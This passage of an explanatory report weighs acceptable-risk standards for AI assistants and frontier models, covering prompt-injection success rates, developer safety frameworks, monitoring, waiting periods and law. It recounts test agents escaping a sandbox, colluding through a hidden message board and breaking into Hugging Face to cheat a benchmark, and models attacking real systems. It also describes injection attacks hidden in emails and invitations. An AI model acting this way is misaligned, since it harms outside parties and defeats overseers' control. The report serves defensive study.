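The browser result of zero successful attacks is a large improvement on the 31.5% success rate that VentureBeat reported for attacks on Opus 4.8 before safeguards, across 129 browser environments. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the zero is for Anthropic's own software, which may include safeguards that the 31.5% leaves out. If the 129 environments were a random sample of browser tasks, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share in which Anthropic's test attacker would succeed, but that bound would not apply to a better attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)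 similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable.

OpenAI publishes less detail about injection. It reported robustness scores of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 (a 3.7% failure rate) and 0.998 for its predecessor, GPT-5.4-thinking (a 0.2% failure rate), so a newer model can be easier to attack than an older one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported a low failure rate when attackers typed injections directly into the chat, but higher rates when the attacks arrived through tools and outside content, as a hidden line in a claims email would. Google's card for Gemini 3 described its mitigations but gave no failure rate.

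These companies' figures cannot be ranked against each other. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's score came from known attacks on one part of the system, whereas Anthropic's attacker adapted to the model's responses. Anthropic has also released models since Opus 5, including Mythos 5.2, discussed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and each needs its own tests.

An attack success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or targets. In late 2025, Anthropic reported a 1.4% attack success rate for its browser extension with Opus 4.5, against an attacker who had 100 attempts in each test environment. The 1.4% is the share of all attempts that worked, not the chance that at least one of the 100 works. That chance would be about 76% if the attempts were independent and every environment equally vulnerable, but could be as low as 1.4% if all the successes fell in the same few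 environments. A buyer should therefore ask for the share of targets that fell at least once, along with the number of attempts.

### Releasing agents that attackers can still fool

AI developers have released browser agents while acknowledging that some attacks will succeed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Developers have tried to reduce the remaining risk by limiting who can use an agent, which websites it can visit and what it can do without asking the user.

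Anthropic first released its Chrome extension in August 2025 as a research preview for 1,000 users. It disclosed that attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time with its safeguards on, down from 23.6% without them. The extension could not open financial sites, and it asked permission before buying or publishing anything or sharing personal data. When Anthropic released a later version more widely, with the 1.4% rate, it explained that browser agents are exposed partly because they can do so much. An attacker who influences one can have it open pages, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

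OpenAI limited what the agent could do in Atlas, the browser it released in October 2025. The agent could not download files, install extensions or run code in the browser, and it paused on sensitive sites, such as those of banks, unless the user was watching. Users could also run it without logging in to their accounts, so that an attacker who hijacked the agent would have less to steal.

Google lists three deterministic defences for its Workspace office software: user confirmation, web address sanitisation, and policies on how the assistant may chain tools. User confirmation still depends on how carefully people approve requests.

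### Whether 99% is good enough

The case for releasing these agents is that they are useful now and no complete defence is available. Companies already give email accounts to employees who may fall for a fraudulent message, and they contain the damage with payment limits and backups. Many attackers will give up sooner than a paid researcher would. Developers also learn from live attacks. Anthropic, for example, ran a one-week bug bounty in which outsiders tried to break its model.

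Willison, the best-known critic of this reasoning, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. He says that if programmers' protection against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, attackers would soon break into their databases. In August 2025, he quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (Willison, 2025).

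Willison's argument is stronger at scale. Suppose an injection on a popular web page succeeds against 1.4% of the agents that read it. If 10,000 agents read the page, about 140 will follow the injected instructions, even though the attacker wrote them only once.

The developers could reply that SQL injection has a complete remedy and prompt injection does not, so Willison's standard would rule out most useful agents. This is partly right, but they can also build agents that can do less harm when an attack succeeds. Willison's standard is most persuasive where one successful attack causes serious harm and nothing outside the model limits that harm.

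If an ordinary program caps the loss, a 1% failure rate may be tolerable. A fraudster who sends the insurer 100 emails, each with a 1% chance of an undeserved refund, will get one refund on average, worth at most £200. The insurer can afford that, and it should notice a policyholder who files 100 claims. The loss would be larger if he posted his best wording online and 1,000 other policyholders each obtained £200, so the insurer also needs a limit on total refunds per day. No similar cap exists for Mrs Patel's medical history, because one disclosure to the wrong person may do all the harm.

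### Who provokes the failure and who is harmed

An attack success rate counts every successful attack equally, no matter who is harmed. A customer who tricks the assistant into insulting him mostly wastes his own time, but a stranger who tricks it into sending him another customer's record harms someone who had no part in the attack.

Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* distinguishes attacks that people submit themselves from malicious content that they share with another user. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated the second kind with emails and calendar invitations that contained hidden instructions. When the victim later asked Google's Gemini assistant about their emails or events, the instructions took effect and could switch on appliances in the victim's home, film the victim over Zoom or find out where the victim was. Google added specific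 protections after the researchers reported the problem, and the researchers then rated the remaining risk between very low and medium.

The person who launches an attack is therefore often not the person it harms, and this applies to jailbreaks as well. A user who gets a chatbot to write phishing emails is attacking the developer's rules, but the recipients of the emails lose their money. For the insurer's customer assistant, the main cases are these:

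| Failure | Who provokes it | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes a rude poem about the insurer | The customer who asked for it | The insurer, if anyone |
| The assistant pays for an invented repair | The customer who made the claim | The insurer |
| The assistant emails Mrs Patel's claim summary to a stranger | Whoever hid the instruction in the garage's invoice | Mrs Patel |
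| The assistant agrees that a leak is covered when it is not | The customer who kept pressing it | The customer |

Few people will try 500 times to get a rude poem, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations may be a fair guide to how often one appears. The invented repair and the stolen summary are worth money to somebody, so the insurer should judge them by what a persistent attacker can achieve.

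The last case matters even though the customer provoked the failure. He may have kept asking only because water was coming through his ceiling and he wanted a clear answer. If he then orders £3,000 of repairs that the insurer refuses to pay for, he bears the cost of the failure without having agreed to.

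## How AI developers set standards for unreleased and released models

An AI developer's internal tool is often a more capable model than any the public can use. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work, before or without public release. Like the insurer, a developer has to guard against outside attackers and careless staff, but the model itself may also take harmful actions that nobody requested. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

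### How the developers word acceptable risk

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main rulebook for severe risks, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold must meet the same standard during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

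In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic no longer makes that promise unconditionally in version 3.0, from February 2026, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do together. The new version also commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports. In a pilot report on the model Claude Opus 4, from October 2025, Anthropic considered whether the model might sabotage work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged that risk "very low" but not negligible.

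Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. In its September 2025 update, the company described its pre-launch reviews as demonstrating how risks had been "reduced to manageable levels". It also extended the reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the critical levels for AI research.

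| Developer | Wording | When the standard applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Before deployment at High, and also during development at Critical |
| Anthropic (October 2024) | Risks "below acceptable levels" | Before training or deployment |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Risks "reduced to manageable levels" | Before a public launch, and before some large internal deployments |

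None of these phrases defines how much risk is too much. Two honest reviewers could see the same test results and disagree about whether a risk is "sufficiently" minimised, so the standard depends largely on who makes the judgement and what evidence they must produce. At OpenAI, the people who can reject a recommendation for more safeguards also run the business, which has an interest in releasing the model.

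OpenAI has since proposed asking for more evidence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument about how risky something is, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

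A safety standard that applies only at deployment gives little protection against a model that does damage during testing. Under the April 2025 rules, a model below Critical had to meet OpenAI's standard only when the company wanted to deploy it. The main model in the July incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It had not been designated Critical either, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described Astra in September 2026 as the first model to receive that designation for cybersecurity.

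### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI reduced their tendency to refuse such work and switched off the classifiers that normally block it. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The models had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal service, which had internet access so that it could download them.

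The isolation was meant to guarantee that no model could reach the internet, whatever it wrote. Its trusted base included the package service, which had previously unknown flaws that the agents found and used. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, but testing had not exposed the problem.

OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that agents that were supposed to work separately left one another messages on the package service and shared what they had learned. After reaching the internet, they looked for the benchmark's answers on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, as well as credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

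The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Most had already found the right answer by a shortcut, but they had read a public description of the benchmark and believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's own grader did not check this, so the cheating did not help. Some agents recognised that they were going beyond the task, and a few refused to take part. One agent hesitated, then went ahead after another sent it the message "GO".

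Hard tasks contributed too. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. An agent with an impossible task, a large computing budget and no acceptable way to give up has more opportunities to try something dangerous.

OpenAI had left off more safeguards than the blocking classifiers. It later tested what some of the others might have done:

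| Safeguard missing from the test | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|
| The instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT | They can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this benchmark |
| Auto-review, which checks an agent's actions | It would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | The current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach |

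These results suggest that existing safeguards could have made a large difference. But the tests favoured the safeguards, because OpenAI ran them already knowing what had happened. A monitor may do worse against a kind of misbehaviour its developers have not seen. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some failures, and in July the agents shared their discoveries with one another.

People also missed chances to intervene. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity brought down the package service. The security team repaired it, but the leaders handling that problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had regained internet access and rebuilt the board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*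 (2026), OpenAI's technical report showed that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI stopped the test on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, and connected the two events the next day. By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, so its defences worked before OpenAI's did.

### What OpenAI changed

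After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. It paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access, and then decided case by case which work could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold.

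Part of the reason was Astra. OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that this model might have critical cyber capabilities. With suitable tools, a model with such capabilities could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The new isolation rules require more than one barrier, so compromising a single workload or supporting service should not be enough to give a model internet access. This improves on an environment that depended on a single package service, provided the barriers do not share a flaw. OpenAI continuously tests the barriers with its own models.

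OpenAI also widened its monitoring. Before July, it focused on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule covers every use with tools. The monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, although this share varies widely.

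When the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Requiring them to justify continuing would have been useful in May, when the tests carried on while the evidence was incomplete.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds the document describes, and most of it dates from 2023.

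### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026. In each, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

OpenAI's models got past a containment barrier, whereas Anthropic's tests lacked the barrier that their designers thought was there. An engineer could have found the open connection with an ordinary check before the test began, without knowing anything about the model's abilities.

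The false instruction made matters worse because attacking an invented company is harmless, so a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything in the four cases. Testers who rely on a model to notice that a supposed simulation is real are using the model as part of the containment, and these models failed in that role.

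### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a fuller account of how its safeguards change as a model moves from training to release. It divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The details below come from a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

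| Stage | What the model can reach | Main defences | What comes before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model |
| Internal deployment | The internet, the company's Slack, its source code and its infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | More safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testers |
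| External deployment | The tasks and environments of individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event | |

OpenAI believes it cannot yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm during research, so it puts containment first. Each piece of work runs in a sandbox with restricted permissions, inside a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer. A network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers.

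OpenAI can also stop its research models centrally through a system called the Control Room, which ends their output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. It is a good deterministic defence because frontier research models stop producing output if the Control Room itself fails.

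The 35 seconds are counted from when a person or program gives the order to stop. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its isolation through a misconfigured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work continued until about two and a half hours had passed. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable model until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. Its policy now is to stop the work automatically when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

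OpenAI calls it a major change in risk when a model leaves the isolated environment and employees start using it for real work. Before allowing this, the company tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions, and replays records of earlier programming sessions to see how it behaves. It applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons to internal use as to public use. Employees who use its programming agent must generally also use Auto-review. Monitoring focuses on attempts to take data out of the company or send confidential information to someone unauthorised.

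Internal deployment therefore replaces a deterministic defence with probabilistic ones when the model gains access to the source code and infrastructure that OpenAI uses to build and run its models. Some of the insurer's controls would still help. For example, a program can block any change to the monitoring system unless two people approve it, regardless of how well aligned the model is.

Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations and uses automated attacks to test the model's robustness. It also reviews alerts from internal use and publishes its test results in a system card. After release, it investigates suspicious users across several accounts, which can reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows. It gives its strongest cybersecurity and life-science capabilities only to people it has vetted.

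Outside tests of the most capable models are part of this last review, so employees may have been using a model for some time before anyone independent examines it. Another developer likewise told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. OpenAI has begun to give outsiders access earlier. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, would assess OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

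### The dispute over internal standards

OpenAI reduced safeguards in July "to allow for full testing of cyber risks", according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If a classifier blocks a model's attack, the testers learn that the classifier worked, but not what the model could have done without it. A criminal who steals the model or gets past the classifier won't face that obstacle, so a developer that tests only the protected version could badly underestimate the danger.

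Defenders of lighter internal controls can also argue that an unreleased model, like the insurer's staff assistant, has few users, and that the company knows them all and can withdraw their access quickly.

Internal use also reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and used by a limited number of employees. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. If OpenAI had released the model after the original tests, customers would have encountered those failures first.

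The opposing argument is that an unreleased model is the least tested and often has the widest access. OpenAI accepts much of this in its November document, which gives three reasons for strict controls on research: the models have not finished their safety training and review, researchers sometimes use much larger groups of agents than customers do (one project used 10,000 on a single mathematical problem), and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

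The number of human users is a reasonable measure of the risk that somebody will misuse a model, but a poor measure of the risk from the model's own actions, which depends more on how many actions it takes and what it can access. A single researcher could start a run with 10,000 agents. A model used only inside a company can also harm outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face.

Competition makes the problem harder. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, its developer can improve the next model faster. It then has a reason to use the model internally as soon as possible, and perhaps to keep it from the public so that competitors cannot use it. A model that works on its successors could also pass its faults on to them, and public testing would come too late to prevent this.

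The two sides are partly talking about different safeguards. Testing a model's full abilities may require removing a classifier that blocks attacks. A monitor that only watches can stay on, because it doesn't change the result unless a person or program acts on an alert. OpenAI had neither safeguard on the July evaluation. The need to test full abilities justifies the missing classifier but not the missing monitor. A test without blocking also needs stronger isolation than ordinary use, because safety then depends more on the isolation.

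The case for reduced safeguards is even weaker for everyday internal use, since employees writing code do not need a model that helps with cyberattacks. OpenAI seems right to use the same classifiers for staff and the public. It is harder to judge whether its alignment tests are good enough to justify giving a new model access to the source code, and the long-task model is evidence that such tests can miss problems.

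### Proposals for a waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for their own AI research. He calls this delay "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly less capable than the new one.

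Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In this forecast, even the 60-day rule would add only about four months. The figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, and a larger gap between successive models would increase the drawbacks of waiting. The figures also measure only the delay, and a waiting period could be worthwhile if testers use it to find a dangerous fault.

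*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) describes how a law could require developers to wait a fixed period before using a new model internally. Developers regularly save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Before using a checkpoint internally, a developer would send an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of that exact version. The developer could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the period ended. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving groups of agents or long tasks, take longer to appear.

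The fingerprint would let the auditor check that the model in use is the one that completed the waiting period. The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the period, and would set a minimum level of capability to avoid burdening harmless models. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter another model that was already causing damage.

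annawang considered stopping further training during the wait as well, but decided against it. Developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Improvements in training methods would also accumulate during the pause, and the next model might then advance by a larger jump. The chosen version leaves training free to continue and restricts only what the company does with the result.

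A waiting period before everyday internal use would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the models broke out during a capability test, which a waiting period allows. Longer testing could even increase the danger if the test environment were insecure. Waiting reduces the risk from using untested models for everyday internal work, so a developer would still need strong isolation and monitoring from the first day of training.

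The AI Futures Project has discussed a longer delay for internal use, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. This would leave more time to discover faults, but it would be much more burdensome than a 60-day wait and would benefit competitors not bound by it.

A developer could instead let its staff use only models that it has already released. Every model used internally would then have been through the public tests, and outsiders would know roughly what the company's own staff could do. But internal use could no longer serve as a trial before release, as it did for the long-task model. The company would also have a reason to release models early, so that its own researchers could use them. Waiting briefly and then allowing limited, fully monitored internal use avoids both problems, but it requires more trust in the company.

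### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

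The Act requires the framework to address catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of this risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

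But SB 53 does not set a level of acceptable risk. Developers decide which thresholds to use for catastrophic risks and which safeguards are enough. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The duty to report incidents is narrow, covering a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception that evades a developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer could argue that it does not have to report a similar incident to the state.

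The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how a company should make its decision. Developers that sign its safety chapter must write down criteria for judging whether each serious risk they identify is acceptable. The criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and developers must leave a margin for error in their estimates and safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, developers must reduce them before going ahead with the model.

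The tiers give outsiders more to check than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimized", because a company cannot easily dismiss a test score that it wrote down in advance, although it still chooses the score. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Code helps companies meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce those duties from 2 August 2026.

In May 2026, OpenAI presented its *Frontier Governance Framework* as an explanation of how its practices align with the California Act and the EU Code, while the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework covers models that OpenAI deploys externally and, in some cases, those it uses internally. Its definition of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls, as happened in July 2026.

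European law may still not cover a model that never leaves the company. The AI Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, treat some internal use as equivalent, but they exempt purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. On that reading, the duties could exclude a research prototype like the one in July, while a model that writes the code for a public chatbot would be harder to exclude.

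## How an organisation chooses the standard for each property

The insurer trains no models, so the frontier developers' frameworks give it little help. It needs a way to turn facts about each assistant, such as what data it handles and who can write to it, into a requirement for each property. Governments and software companies already use several such methods, and in most of them it matters little whether a tool is internal or external.

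### Impact levels

US federal agencies rate each system by the harm a failure could do. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199, covers three kinds of failure. Confidentiality fails when someone sees information without permission, integrity when someone improperly changes or destroys it, and availability when people cannot get at it. The agency gives each kind a level:

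| Level | Expected effect | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | May include deaths or life-threatening injuries |

An agency rates each type of information separately. For each kind of failure, the system's level is the highest level given to any of its information. If a purchasing system holds contract details rated moderate for confidentiality and office paperwork rated low, the whole system is rated moderate for confidentiality. Other NIST publications list the minimum controls for each level.

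An insurer's staff assistant that searches only the office handbook would rate low for confidentiality on this scale. If the insurer adds claim files, and one contains the new address of a woman hiding from a violent former partner, the rating rises to high. The high rating then also applies to questions about the car park, so the insurer might do better to run two separate assistants.

Each organisation needs to define the levels for itself. Clayton State University, in the US state of Georgia, found that definitions written for bodies such as the army and the CIA did not scale well to a university, so it wrote its own. The levels measure only impact, and NIST tells agencies to combine them with information about threats and weaknesses.

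NIST did not design its existing controls around language models, so it is preparing control overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines these as fully specified sets of controls adapted from a standard baseline. NIST plans separate overlays for predictive AI, assistants built on language models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. According to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project took that name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The only overlay text on the project's page at that point was a January outline for predictive AI, so the insurer cannot yet look up the controls for its assistants there.

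### Microsoft's bug bar

Microsoft's security staff use a published table, called the bug bar, to rate how serious each reported flaw is. A prompt injection is rated critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click at least once, the rating drops to important. Microsoft does not count an injection as a vulnerability if it changes the model's answer but has neither of these effects.

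Microsoft rates some flaws according to the data they expose. A flaw that reveals what other users typed is rated important if the text is confidential, and low if it is general or public. Revealing the developer's own instructions to the model does not count as a vulnerability. Microsoft always gives priority to fixing flaws rated important or critical.

The insurer could apply the same scale before it builds anything and require a deterministic defence wherever a single failure would rate as critical. This requirement would cover an email that makes the customer assistant send out someone else's record. It would also cover EchoLeak, which affected an internal tool, because the security ratings do not depend on who the tool is for.

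Microsoft does use the distinction between internal and external tools for harmful content, such as hate speech, where it concentrates on finished services rather than experimental or internal-only systems. This is reasonable for a rude poem that only a few testers will read. It would be a poor way to decide how accurate the staff assistant must be, because a handler who believes a wrong answer about a policy can pass it on to customers.

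Other companies may soon share a scale for jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had proposed one in June 2026 and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*, text as amended in July 2026). The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then apply controls to the risks that design cannot eliminate, and give information and training to the organisations that use the system. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand, and keep reviewing the risks for as long as the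 system is in use.

The article does not set a level of acceptable risk or specify who should judge it. But its order of measures favours guarantees, because a provider that could rule out a disclosure by design would struggle to justify a filter that only makes disclosure rarer.

The duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) moved the starting date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly after it, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

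Most of the insurer's work falls outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance in that category, but not for motor and home insurance. They also exclude claims management, even for health insurance, although the Commission accepts that the outcome might affect what the customer gets from the policy. The insurer would still be unwise to assume that claims errors are harmless, because a wrongly refused operation can hurt a patient as much as a refused policy. The guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

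The same guidelines show that whether a tool is internal matters little under this law. One example is a chatbot that only a benefits office's staff can use. If it answers legal questions about whether a particular applicant qualifies for care benefits, it is high-risk, because its answers influence the decision. If it only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, and the case handler has to review them, it is exempt.

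### Who signs for the risk

US federal practice is clearer than Article 9 about who decides. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* requires a senior official to determine whether the risk of running a system is acceptable. The official receives a summary, a security and privacy plan, assessment results, and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses.

By signing, the official explicitly accepts the risk to the organisation, individuals and other organisations, according to *CA-6*, CSF Tools' copy of the relevant NIST control. The official becomes responsible and accountable for the security and privacy risks of using the system, and either oversees its budget or is responsible for the work it supports. The official may not also be the system's owner because of the conflict of interest, as revolveruk30 explains in *800-137*.

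At the insurer, the manager whose bonus depends on launching the customer assistant should not be the one who accepts its risk. The director of claims would be a better choice because she has the authority to spend money on controls and to switch the assistant off. The document she signs should state the accepted failure rate, the worst single outcome, the assumptions behind each guarantee and the date the approval expires. A form that says only "residual risk: low" would commit her to almost nothing, since nobody could later show that the risk was higher than she had accepted.

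Her signature cannot give Mrs Patel's consent. It establishes who must answer for the decision if her record gets out.

### The lethal trifecta

Two widely used rules are based on what an agent can do, regardless of whether it is labelled internal or external. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the combination behind attacks such as EchoLeak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the data theft.

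The rule works well on a flaw in the official connector between AI agents and GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Anyone could post a comment on a public project. An agent using the connector could read that comment, open its user's private code, and publish a proposed change containing what it found. None of these abilities looks alarming alone, and a programmer might well have described the agent as a private work tool. The trifecta lets an organisation identify the danger without guessing how the attacker will word the comment.

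The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers*, so it misses other attacks. Suppose an agent at the insurer reads incoming letters and can cancel policies, but cannot send data outside. An instruction hidden in a letter could still make the agent cancel Mr Jones's cover the week before his house floods.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens its third part. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

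- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as cancelling a policy. An agent that needs all three must not act on its own, so a person has to approve its actions or the developer needs another reliable check.

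The rule works well for Meta's example of an internal programming agent. Because the agent changes live company systems, it has B and C. Its developers want to run it at scale with few human approvals, so it must do without A. They track who wrote each piece of data and filter out anything from an untrusted author before the agent reads it. "Internal" then means that nobody outside the company wrote what the agent reads, which an engineer can check.

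An agent can also change its pair of properties partway through a session. The insurer's assistant might look up repair prices on garages' websites, then permanently lose web access when it opens its first claim file. Instructions it picked up from a website could still distort its answer, but could not make it send the file anywhere.

The rule misses some harm from agents with only A and C. In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison noted that untrusted input and the power to change state can do damage without any private data. For example, a bot that reads public comments and posts replies from the insurer's account could be tricked by a comment into announcing that all flood claims must arrive by Friday. A developer could count the account as a sensitive system, which would give the bot B as well, but then whether the bot breaks the rule depends on how strictly each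 developer reads "sensitive".

Meta says the rule supplements other precautions and does not address some dangers, including an agent's own mistakes and users who approve requests without checking them. The rule therefore cannot help with accuracy, because a model can misread a policy even when nobody is attacking it.

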